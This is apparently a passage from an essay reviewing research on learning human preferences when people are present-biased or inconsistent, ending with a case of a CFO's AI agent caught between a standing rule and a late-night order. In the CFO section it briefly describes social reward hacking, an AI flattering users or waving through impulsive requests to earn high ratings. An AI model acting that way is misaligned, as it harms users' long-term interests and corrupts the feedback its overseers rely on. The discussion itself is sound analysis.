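Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and ask how much a machine could learn with a few modest assumptions. They illustrate the risk of specifying a bias in advance with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A program that could explain the delay only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

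Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, so they add one of two assumptions. Either the person is fairly good at getting what they want, or the observer already knows what they want in some tasks and can learn their biases there. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network's inaccuracy worsened the results by far more than learning the biases improved them.

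Better networks could lessen that drawback, but biases may not carry over from one task to another. In the Berkeley experiment, a person's present bias about money barely predicted their present bias about work. An observer who learned how present-biased someone is from their late bill payments might therefore misjudge their choices about chocolate.

Other work suggests that imperfect decisions can be informative. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person has to trade off two kinds of mistake. It shows that an observer can more easily tell how the person weighs the two mistakes when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. Borderline cases reveal more about which mistake a person is keener to avoid, since almost everyone agrees on clear ones. But the analysis covers single decisions,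 not plans that people make and then abandon.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach a reward. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell from their choice which one that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they like best. The observer learns more from the optimist, but has to know about the optimism to interpret the choice correctly.

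### Knowing the bias may not be enough

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts and has unlimited data. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership for 1 unit, exercise in the next period at a loss of 16, and gain 30 in the period after that. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

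A naive person buys a gym membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person doesn't buy one. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who buys the membership and exercises because they stick to their first preference. To predict what someone will do, an observer therefore has to know both their discount function and how they deal with their own inconsistency.

Even an observer who knows this can't generally work out what the person would do if they discounted differently. In the chocolate example, suppose the observer knows that the person gives tomorrow's harm half its weight, and has correctly inferred from their choices that eating is worth 1 to them at night. The pleasure could be 5 and the harm 8 (5 − 4 = 1), or the pleasure could be 1.5 and the harm 1 (1.5 − 0.5 = 1). Without present bias, the person would skip the chocolate in the first case and eat it in the second.

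An observer could test whether the person would pay in the morning to have the chocolate locked away, but to interpret the result, the observer would also need to know whether the person likes or dislikes being bound for its own sake. Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity of this kind remains in almost any environment with a fixed end, unless the two ways of discounting give the first period of delay the same relative weight.

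Their proof allows a person to attach any value to any action. Evans and colleagues could reach more definite conclusions partly because they assumed that their walkers cared about a few restaurants and not, for instance, about enjoying a detour. Such assumptions are often sensible, but the conclusions then depend on them as well as on the behaviour.

### More use, less benefit

Online platforms routinely infer what people want from clicks and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl out of kindness, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

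In their model, a reflective system decides whether to visit a platform, taking into account how the visit is likely to go. After each item, an impulsive system moves straight on to the next with probability p. If it doesn't, the reflective system can choose to leave. The chance that the reflective system still wants more after an item is q. Each item is worth v on average until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards, while the time spent on each item could have been worth W elsewhere. The average benefit of a visit and the average number of items viewed are

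benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the items they kept viewing after they had had enough. The table shows what happens as the impulsive pull grows, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Impulsive pull (p) | Average items viewed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
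| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured success by how much people view would seem to be improving until its users suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". When the platform can change only p, the content people view most leaves them with no benefit.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and better content raises q from 0.5 to 0.75, the person views four items and gains 8. If q stays at 0.5 and p rises to two-thirds, they also view four items but gain only 2, so visit length alone isn't enough to tell which change occurred. People can also stay longer without any impulsive pull, for example when a platform replaces one short instructional video with a series of long ones that are less useful per minute.

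The platform in this model tries to benefit its users but mistakes viewing for benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using satisfaction surveys to check how the two are related. As visits get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if the impulsive pull is stronger than the reflective interest (p is greater than q) and eventually rises if it is weaker. The number of people who choose to visit at all is also informative, because the reflective system makes that decision.

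The model explains how more use could mean less benefit, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones, so the guest's wish to be rid of the crisps counts for more than the wish to eat them.

### Training the algorithm

Users who understand how a platform learns can try to teach it what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a certain singer. The singer's songs distract them and keep them listening for longer, so an algorithm that maximises listening time is likely to recommend them. The listener's reflective system controls whether they accept each recommendation, and their impulsive system controls how long they listen.

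The listener can refuse the singer's songs to show that they prefer calm music, but then misses whatever enjoyment those songs would have brought. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to them and the singer's songs are worth 8. Always accepting the singer brings 8 each time. Refusing once brings nothing now and 10 each time afterwards. If γ is the weight the listener gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one, refusing is worthwhile only if γ is above 8/10. Shirali expresses this as how far ahead the person looks, 1/(1 − γ), which must be greater than

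10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations

If the singer's songs were worth 9, the listener would have to look more than ten recommendations ahead. Listeners therefore have to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is almost as good as the better one. A listener who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the singer's songs every time, and the algorithm never learns what they would rather hear. This threshold applies when such listeners are too small a group to change what the algorithm recommends by default.

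A button for showing disinterest can reduce the burden if clicking it is a small enough nuisance to be worthwhile. Suppose a click takes away 1 unit of enjoyment and the singer's songs hold the listener's attention for twice as long as calm music. The listener can then click and still accept the song almost half the time, which gives up less enjoyment than always refusing. They need to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5.

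Shirali assumes that people know how much they value each kind of content and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The model also gives the reflective system full control over whether to start, which the chocolate eater doesn't seem to have at night.

### Asking people what they want

A platform could avoid some of this guesswork by asking users what they want. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how well people can explain when they want an AI system to draft an email. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work each saw 15 pairs of imaginary situations and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have help. The situations differed in the email's urgency, the effort it required, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine.

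Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, with an average rank of 2.06. But urgency barely correlated with how often they chose a situation, while effort correlated fairly strongly (0.60). Participants mentioned urgency in about 20 per cent of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66 per cent of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort.

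They then compared rules for predicting the choices. A rule based on participants' stated priorities was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent for one that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3 per cent for one based on participants' behaviour. Lai and colleagues call the mismatch between stated priorities and behaviour a complete inversion of preferences, but this seems too strong, because participants ranked effort a close second, at 2.18, and the rules' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. The behavioural rule also had an advantage, because its weights came from the participants' own choices.

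The study gives designers a reason not to rely only on what people say about themselves. It doesn't show that behaviour is a better guide to what people want, because Lai and colleagues scored each rule by how well it predicted their choices. By that standard, the best rule for the chocolate eater would be to offer chocolate every night.

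## Whose side should an AI assistant take when a person's wishes conflict?

An AI agent that can sign contracts or spend money sometimes has to act on one of a person's wishes and against another. Schrage's August 2026 working paper, *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent manages contract renewals. The CFO tells the agent to flag any renewal that raises the price by more than 5 per cent before accepting it. At 11 p.m., the CFO orders it to push such a renewal through anyway.

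The two instructions conflict if the CFO made the rule to be sure of thinking before agreeing to a large increase. Otherwise they hardly conflict, because the agent could flag the renewal and accept it a second later. At 11 p.m. the CFO may be too tired to think and may only want to clear their queue. But they may have a good reason to accept, such as a supplier who will cut off the service at midnight, or they may have decided that 5 per cent was too strict.

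Economists usually worry that an agent will put its own interests first, like the careless bank employee in Shefrin and Thaler's comparison. Schrage worries that even a perfectly faithful agent can serve the wrong self, because its principal is made up of several.

### Obeying the latest instruction

The simplest policy is to do what the CFO says now. They wrote the rule, so they know about it, and they may have learned something since. Schelling pointed out that people can release themselves from promises they made to themselves, and by that reasoning the order at 11 p.m. cancels the rule. An agent that kept asking people whether they meant what they said would also be tiresome, since a new instruction usually replaces an old one.

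This policy suits a person with one stable set of preferences who has received new information. It also suits Strotz's successive selves, if whichever self is present has the right to decide. But if the CFO is just tired, the agent serves an impulse. Schrage expects this to be the usual outcome, because the market rewards agents that remove friction.

An agent's speed makes the problem worse, much as instant credit does for the savers in Laibson's model. Without an agent, a CFO might have had to wait for the supplier's office to open, and would have slept in the meantime, but an agent can sign at 11 p.m.

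An agent might even learn to encourage the impulse. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social cues such as flattery to gain high ratings, longer conversations or other short-term rewards in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. If the CFO rates the agent as soon as each task ends, and the agent learns from those ratings, it could learn that letting renewals through at night without objection earns the best scores.

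### Holding people to what they said earlier

A commitment tool would instead refuse to accept the renewal before morning, whatever the CFO says. The CFO presumably wrote the rule with nights like this in mind, and a rule that can be waived on request gives them little protection. This answer assumes either a sophisticated person with successive selves or a planner who imposes a rule on a doer.

Many people already use such tools to limit their screen time. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Freedom, a program that can block websites with no way to override the block, with Apple's Screen Time, whose limits the user can dismiss with a tap. Stricter tools generally reduce use more, but they frustrate people, who may then abandon them. They also block things people need, such as a tutorial on YouTube.

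Lukoff and colleagues tested a looser commitment with 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Participants watched videos through a study app for three weeks. In one week the app opened with recommended videos (Explore), and in another it opened with a search box and hid the recommendations (Focus). In the final week they could toggle between the two (Switch). After using the app, they rated the experience from 1 to 7.

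| Median | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes of use in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Focus and Switch both scored significantly higher than Explore on all three ratings, but Switch clearly beat Focus only on satisfaction. Switch's results are surprising if commitment works by binding a later self, because its users could leave Focus with one tap. Lukoff and colleagues think Switch helped by keeping temptations out of sight at the start. Participants often searched in Focus, watched what they had come for, and only then turned on the recommendations.

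The comparison probably favours Switch, which always came last. Explore was also an unusually poor alternative, since it added the word "viral" to every search and couldn't personalise its recommendations. Still, the result suggests a milder way to enforce the CFO's rule. The agent could leave expensive renewals out of the evening queue but let the CFO look for them.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an AI assistant that sides with the user's very recent past self. The user types what they intend to do at the computer, and the assistant asks two questions to clarify it. A language model then checks the screen every two seconds. If the user seems to have drifted, the assistant sends a notification that they can dismiss. The user decides what counts as drifting, so if they plan to relax with YouTube, the assistant treats work messages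 as the distraction.

Twenty-two people used this assistant, a simple reminder of their stated intention, and a program that only logged their activity, each for a week. They spent an estimated 10.4 per cent of their time off task with the assistant, compared with 16.6 per cent with the reminder. They also rated their activity as slightly closer to what they had intended (4.44 against 4.23), but found the assistant more disruptive. The size of the improvement is uncertain because a language model estimated the time off task, and its estimates correlated only weakly with participants' own ratings (−0.20). Some of the benefit may not require AI, since 17 of the 22 said that typing an intention for the reminder was helpful in itself.

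Schrage objects that an agent that enforces someone's earlier preferences keeps them from becoming anyone they hadn't already committed to being. The danger depends on how long those preferences stay in force. In Choi and colleagues' study, sessions lasted about 46 minutes on average, after which the user could state a new intention. The CFO's rule, however, has no end date. If the CFO wrote it when prices were rising by 2 per cent a year and they are now rising by 7 per cent, strict enforcement would bind the CFO to a judgment they no longer have any reason to share.

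### A charter and a record of departures

Schrage says that at 11 p.m. the agent should record that the renewal exceeds the limit and that the CFO has asked to override it, and then show the CFO the conflict instead of complying or refusing.

The agent's authority to do this comes from a charter, a set of standing instructions the CFO wrote beforehand. In Schrage's sample charter, the CFO tells the agent not to assume that their latest instruction overrides their earlier commitments. When the two conflict, the agent must show the CFO what they committed to and what they would lose by going ahead. For important decisions, it must also ask what has changed: an assumption, the criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off. If nothing has changed, it must point that out. The CFO expressly keeps the right to learn, reconsider and reverse earlier decisions, and doesn't promise to be consistent.

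Schrage also proposes a stronger device, "reflective escrow", for decisions with serious consequences. The agent finishes the work but withholds the result until the person revises their instruction in at least one of those four respects, rather than just rewording it.

The agent would record what the CFO committed to, what it proposed and what the CFO finally did. Schrage would use this record to calculate, for example, how often the CFO accepts proposals unchanged. A CFO who revises one recommendation in seventeen accepts about 94 per cent, but could be either an expert with a very good agent or a tired person who has stopped reading. Schrage therefore compares such figures to a heart rate, which is evidence but not a diagnosis.

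Like Schelling, Schrage assumes several selves with no superself above them. For his purposes, a self exists only insofar as it can bind the others, so the record of commitments and overrides reveals the selves. He says the charter has authority because the CFO wrote it after reflection, at a distance from temptation, and willing to be judged by what happens later.

Distance from temptation is a biased test because it favors the CFO at nine in the morning. Schelling warned about the same bias when he pointed out that he wrote only while awake. Willingness to be judged by results is a better basis for choosing between the selves, because the results could count against either one. If the CFO made twelve late overrides in a year and eight turned out well, they would have a reason to raise the limit rather than try harder to keep it.

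This works for a CFO because profit gives both selves a common measure. A diner has no such measure for weighing the pleasure of dessert against the regret, and Schrage himself writes that there is "no exchange rate" between a person's selves.

An agent sometimes has to either comply or refuse. If the contract can wait, the agent can point out the conflict and hold the renewal until morning, which does little harm, although it lets the morning self decide. If the service stops at midnight, waiting amounts to refusing. It then seems better for the agent to point out the conflict and do as the CFO says, because the CFO may know why the renewal matters and the rule required only a flag.

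Schrage predicts, without reporting an experiment, that over the next decade people who use agents to avoid deliberating will diverge from people who examine where their actions departed from their plans. He expects the first group to report rising satisfaction and productivity, so surveys measuring these would not show what the group had lost. He accepts that most people won't want to deliberate about every choice, and would reserve the charter for high-stakes decisions.

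A detailed record of someone's weak moments could also be useful to their employer. Schrage would let employees write their own charters and limit the company to checking that a charter exists, that the employee agreed to it and that departures from it are visible. But a CFO who knew the board could see every override might follow the rule to protect their job, and the record would then be weaker evidence of what they wanted.

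### What would the person choose after thinking it through?

Both of the CFO's instructions might be mistaken. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to bring people closer to what they would choose if they carefully considered all the information available at the time. If D is the choice someone makes in circumstances X, and D* is the choice they would make on full consideration, their error is

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

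Suppose the CFO would accept an increase of up to 8 per cent at 11 p.m. but only up to 6 per cent on full consideration. The 11 p.m. limit is then 2 percentage points too high, and the 5 per cent rule, if treated as a strict limit, is 1 point too low.

Ludwig and colleagues use the formula to show what other approaches take for granted.

| Approach | Assumption about the error | What the agent would do |
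|---|---|---|
| Respect every choice | It is zero, or close to it | Accept the renewal |
| Nudge everyone the same way | It has the same direction for everyone | Discourage all large increases |
| Recommend what similar people chose | It averages out to zero | Copy what similar CFOs do |
| Aim for considered judgment | It varies between people and situations | Help this CFO think about this renewal |

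An algorithm can help by explaining the options, supplying predictions and pointing out common mistakes. The CFO's agent might explain the renewal clause in plain English, estimate the cost of changing suppliers, and ask whether the money already spent on this supplier's software is influencing the decision. In a classic experiment, 85 per cent of students said they would pay to finish a nearly complete aeroplane that a competitor had already surpassed. Most rejected the same investment when the question didn't mention the money already spent. Ludwig and colleagues gave the version that mentioned it to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which advised ignoring that money.

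It is harder to know whether such help brings anyone closer to D*. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users more information and different framings of the decision. If a user's choice stays the same, it may be their considered one. The agent could show the CFO the increase as a percentage, then as a sum of money, then beside a rival's price.

Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect, and stability does seem a doubtful guide. The dieter who starves for most of the week might pass, while a thoughtful person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument would fail.

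The approach also assumes that a person has one considered preference beneath their errors, which Infante and colleagues doubt. The CFO might think carefully and still be torn between saving money and keeping a reliable supplier. There would then be no D* to find, and an agent that claimed to have found one would be imposing its own view.

### Correcting the harm people do to their future selves

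In *Brave new world?* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes AI-powered "choice engines", which use information about a person's situation and preferences to recommend what to choose. He hopes they will reduce "internalities", the harms that people do to their future selves. For example, a present-biased buyer might turn down a car that costs $800 more but saves $8,000 in fuel. A choice engine could recommend that car as the best one for them.

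Sunstein thinks personal advice could avoid a weakness of policies that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on the people they are meant to help. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A warning on every expensive renewal could fail in the same way as calorie labels, because a tired CFO would click past a warning that a careful one would read.

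Choice engines don't have to be paternalistic. One might simply let the CFO choose between accepting the increase, negotiating and changing suppliers. A moderately paternalistic one might ask whether the CFO was sure and require several clicks, and a highly paternalistic one might block the renewal. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, because people care about different things.

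Suppose pushing the renewal through tonight saves the CFO trouble worth 3 but leaves them worse off by c later. With a present-bias parameter β of 0.5, they push it through if c is below 6. A choice engine that removed the present bias would recommend this only if c were below 3. Its recommendation therefore differs from the CFO's choice when c is between 3 and 6. Calling the CFO's choice in that range an error means adopting O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion. In planner–doer terms, the engine follows the planner's preferences over those of the present-biased doer.

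In this case, though, the company would bear most of the cost. Sunstein would call that an externality, a cost that one person imposes on others. That cost gives the agent a reason to object even if the CFO at 11 p.m. is the better judge of their own interests.

In a later paper, *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can respect freedom and dignity partly by adapting to each person. He also warns that their makers might exploit people's biases instead of correcting them, and calls for legal safeguards. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is "that it works". Liberals such as Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because people usually know their own situation best. That defence weakens if a machine has better information about that situation than they do, even if they can still ignore it. For example, a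 CFO could still overrule an agent that had been right about the last two hundred renewals, but would have little reason to think about the next renewal.

An assistant can also try to make the future self more vivid without recommending anything. In 2024, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues let young adults chat with an AI-generated version of themselves at 60. Among the study's 344 participants, those who had the conversation reported less anxiety and a stronger connection with their future selves. The study doesn't show that anyone became more patient, because these results concern feelings rather than choices. A simulated future self is also a guess about what that person will care about. If the CFO's agent let the CFO talk to a simulation of who they will be next quarter, the simulation's designer would have considerable influence over which of the CFO's conflicting wishes it favored.

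### When the agent changes what the person wants

Working with an agent for a year may change what a CFO wants. If the agent makes every renewal easy, for example, a 7 per cent increase may start to seem normal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should regulate both how well a system satisfies people's preferences and how it changes them.

They picture a person's preferences as layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments about who to be, and general values. All of these change with experience, including experience of the system. The system should try to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five limits:

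- It may create only a limited amount of conflict between the layers.
- The person, looking back at the end, shouldn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- The person's preferences may not move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Factual mistakes that affect the person's preferences shouldn't get worse.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

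At 11 p.m., the fourth limit would forbid the agent from misleading the CFO about what rival suppliers charge. The fifth would favour a one-month extension over a three-year contract.

To apply the third limit, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences at each date, θ, with what they would have been under some baseline. They add up the distances and require the total to stay within a budget, B:

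Σ distance(θ with the agent, θ under the baseline) ≤ B

Suppose that without the agent, the CFO would have kept favouring a 5 per cent limit for the next four quarters. With the agent, they come to favour 5.5, 6, 6.5 and then 7 per cent. The distances are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5, so the agent would exceed a budget of 4.

Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the distance at each date, intending to limit the speed of change, but the cap as they define it doesn't do this. With a cap of 2, an agent that moved the CFO from 5 to 7 per cent in the first quarter would pass, just as the gradual agent does. Only the total budget would count against the faster agent, because its distances add up to 8.

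The second limit works only with the third, because people can't recognize a problem in hindsight if the agent has changed what they care about. For example, an agent that persuaded the CFO to stop caring about prices would leave the CFO content with a year of expensive renewals.

The budget's usefulness depends on its baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. It could be the CFO with no agent, or the CFO with a good human assistant, who would also influence the CFO. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. They sketch the framework without testing it experimentally.

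Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the action is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. This resembles the multiself Pareto criterion, and Kanwal and Tran object that a system following it would often do nothing. In the renewal case, doing nothing favors one side. If the morning CFO opposes the renewal and the evening CFO wants it, the agent may not renew, so the morning CFO gets what they want.

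### Rules that people keep for themselves

An agent that always stops the CFO might leave them less able to stop themselves. Bénabou and Tirole's model implies that a CFO whose agent had blocked every late renewal for a year would have a perfect record but wouldn't have learned whether they could hold back without the agent.

On this point, flagging a renewal is better than blocking it, because a CFO who sees the flag and decides to wait has resisted and can remember doing so. Kirk and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants sometimes add friction so that people don't lose their skills.

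Ainslie thinks people protect their personal rules by failing to notice lapses, which would be difficult if the agent logged each one. The log would also make tonight's override a clearer precedent, giving the CFO more reason to resist it. But after a few entries, the CFO might conclude from the log that they never keep the rule, and might give up on it.

Asking what has changed carries a risk as well. Someone who has to give a reason for every exception may become good at inventing reasons, and a language model could supply a plausible one in seconds. Schrage says that a revision which "costs nothing to fake" was never a commitment, but he doesn't explain how an agent would recognise a fake. Ainslie considers an excuse good if it seldom comes up and is hard to arrange. The agent could apply that test by telling the CFO how many times they had already given the same reason this year.

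There is little direct evidence about whether digital help weakens self-control. In interviews about the assistant that monitored their screens, 10 of Choi and colleagues' 22 participants described benefits that carried over to life away from the computer, such as going to bed earlier. But Choi and colleagues warn that people might come to depend on the assistant to regulate themselves. Each participant used it for only a week, which is too short to settle the question. A better test would be to take the assistant away after several months and compare people's self-control with what it was before they had it.

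### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers have begun to publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that people need to be able to see, question and improve the trade-offs in these rules. This ability seems especially important when an assistant may have to choose between two of its user's wishes.

OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own best decisions. The models should try to understand a user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate, without steering the user towards an agenda. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's Claude models to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life. Under either set of rules, an agent would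 have good reason to mention the 5 per cent limit at 11 p.m. But these principles don't determine which wish should prevail if the CFO listens and still wants the renewal.

OpenAI also ranks instructions by who gives them, with its own first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. This ranking alone doesn't settle which of two instructions from the same CFO to follow. But if the company, as the developer, built the 5 per cent rule into its agent, the rule would outrank the CFO's order at 11 p.m. The CFO could then lose the power to override their own rule because it had been entered as a developer instruction.
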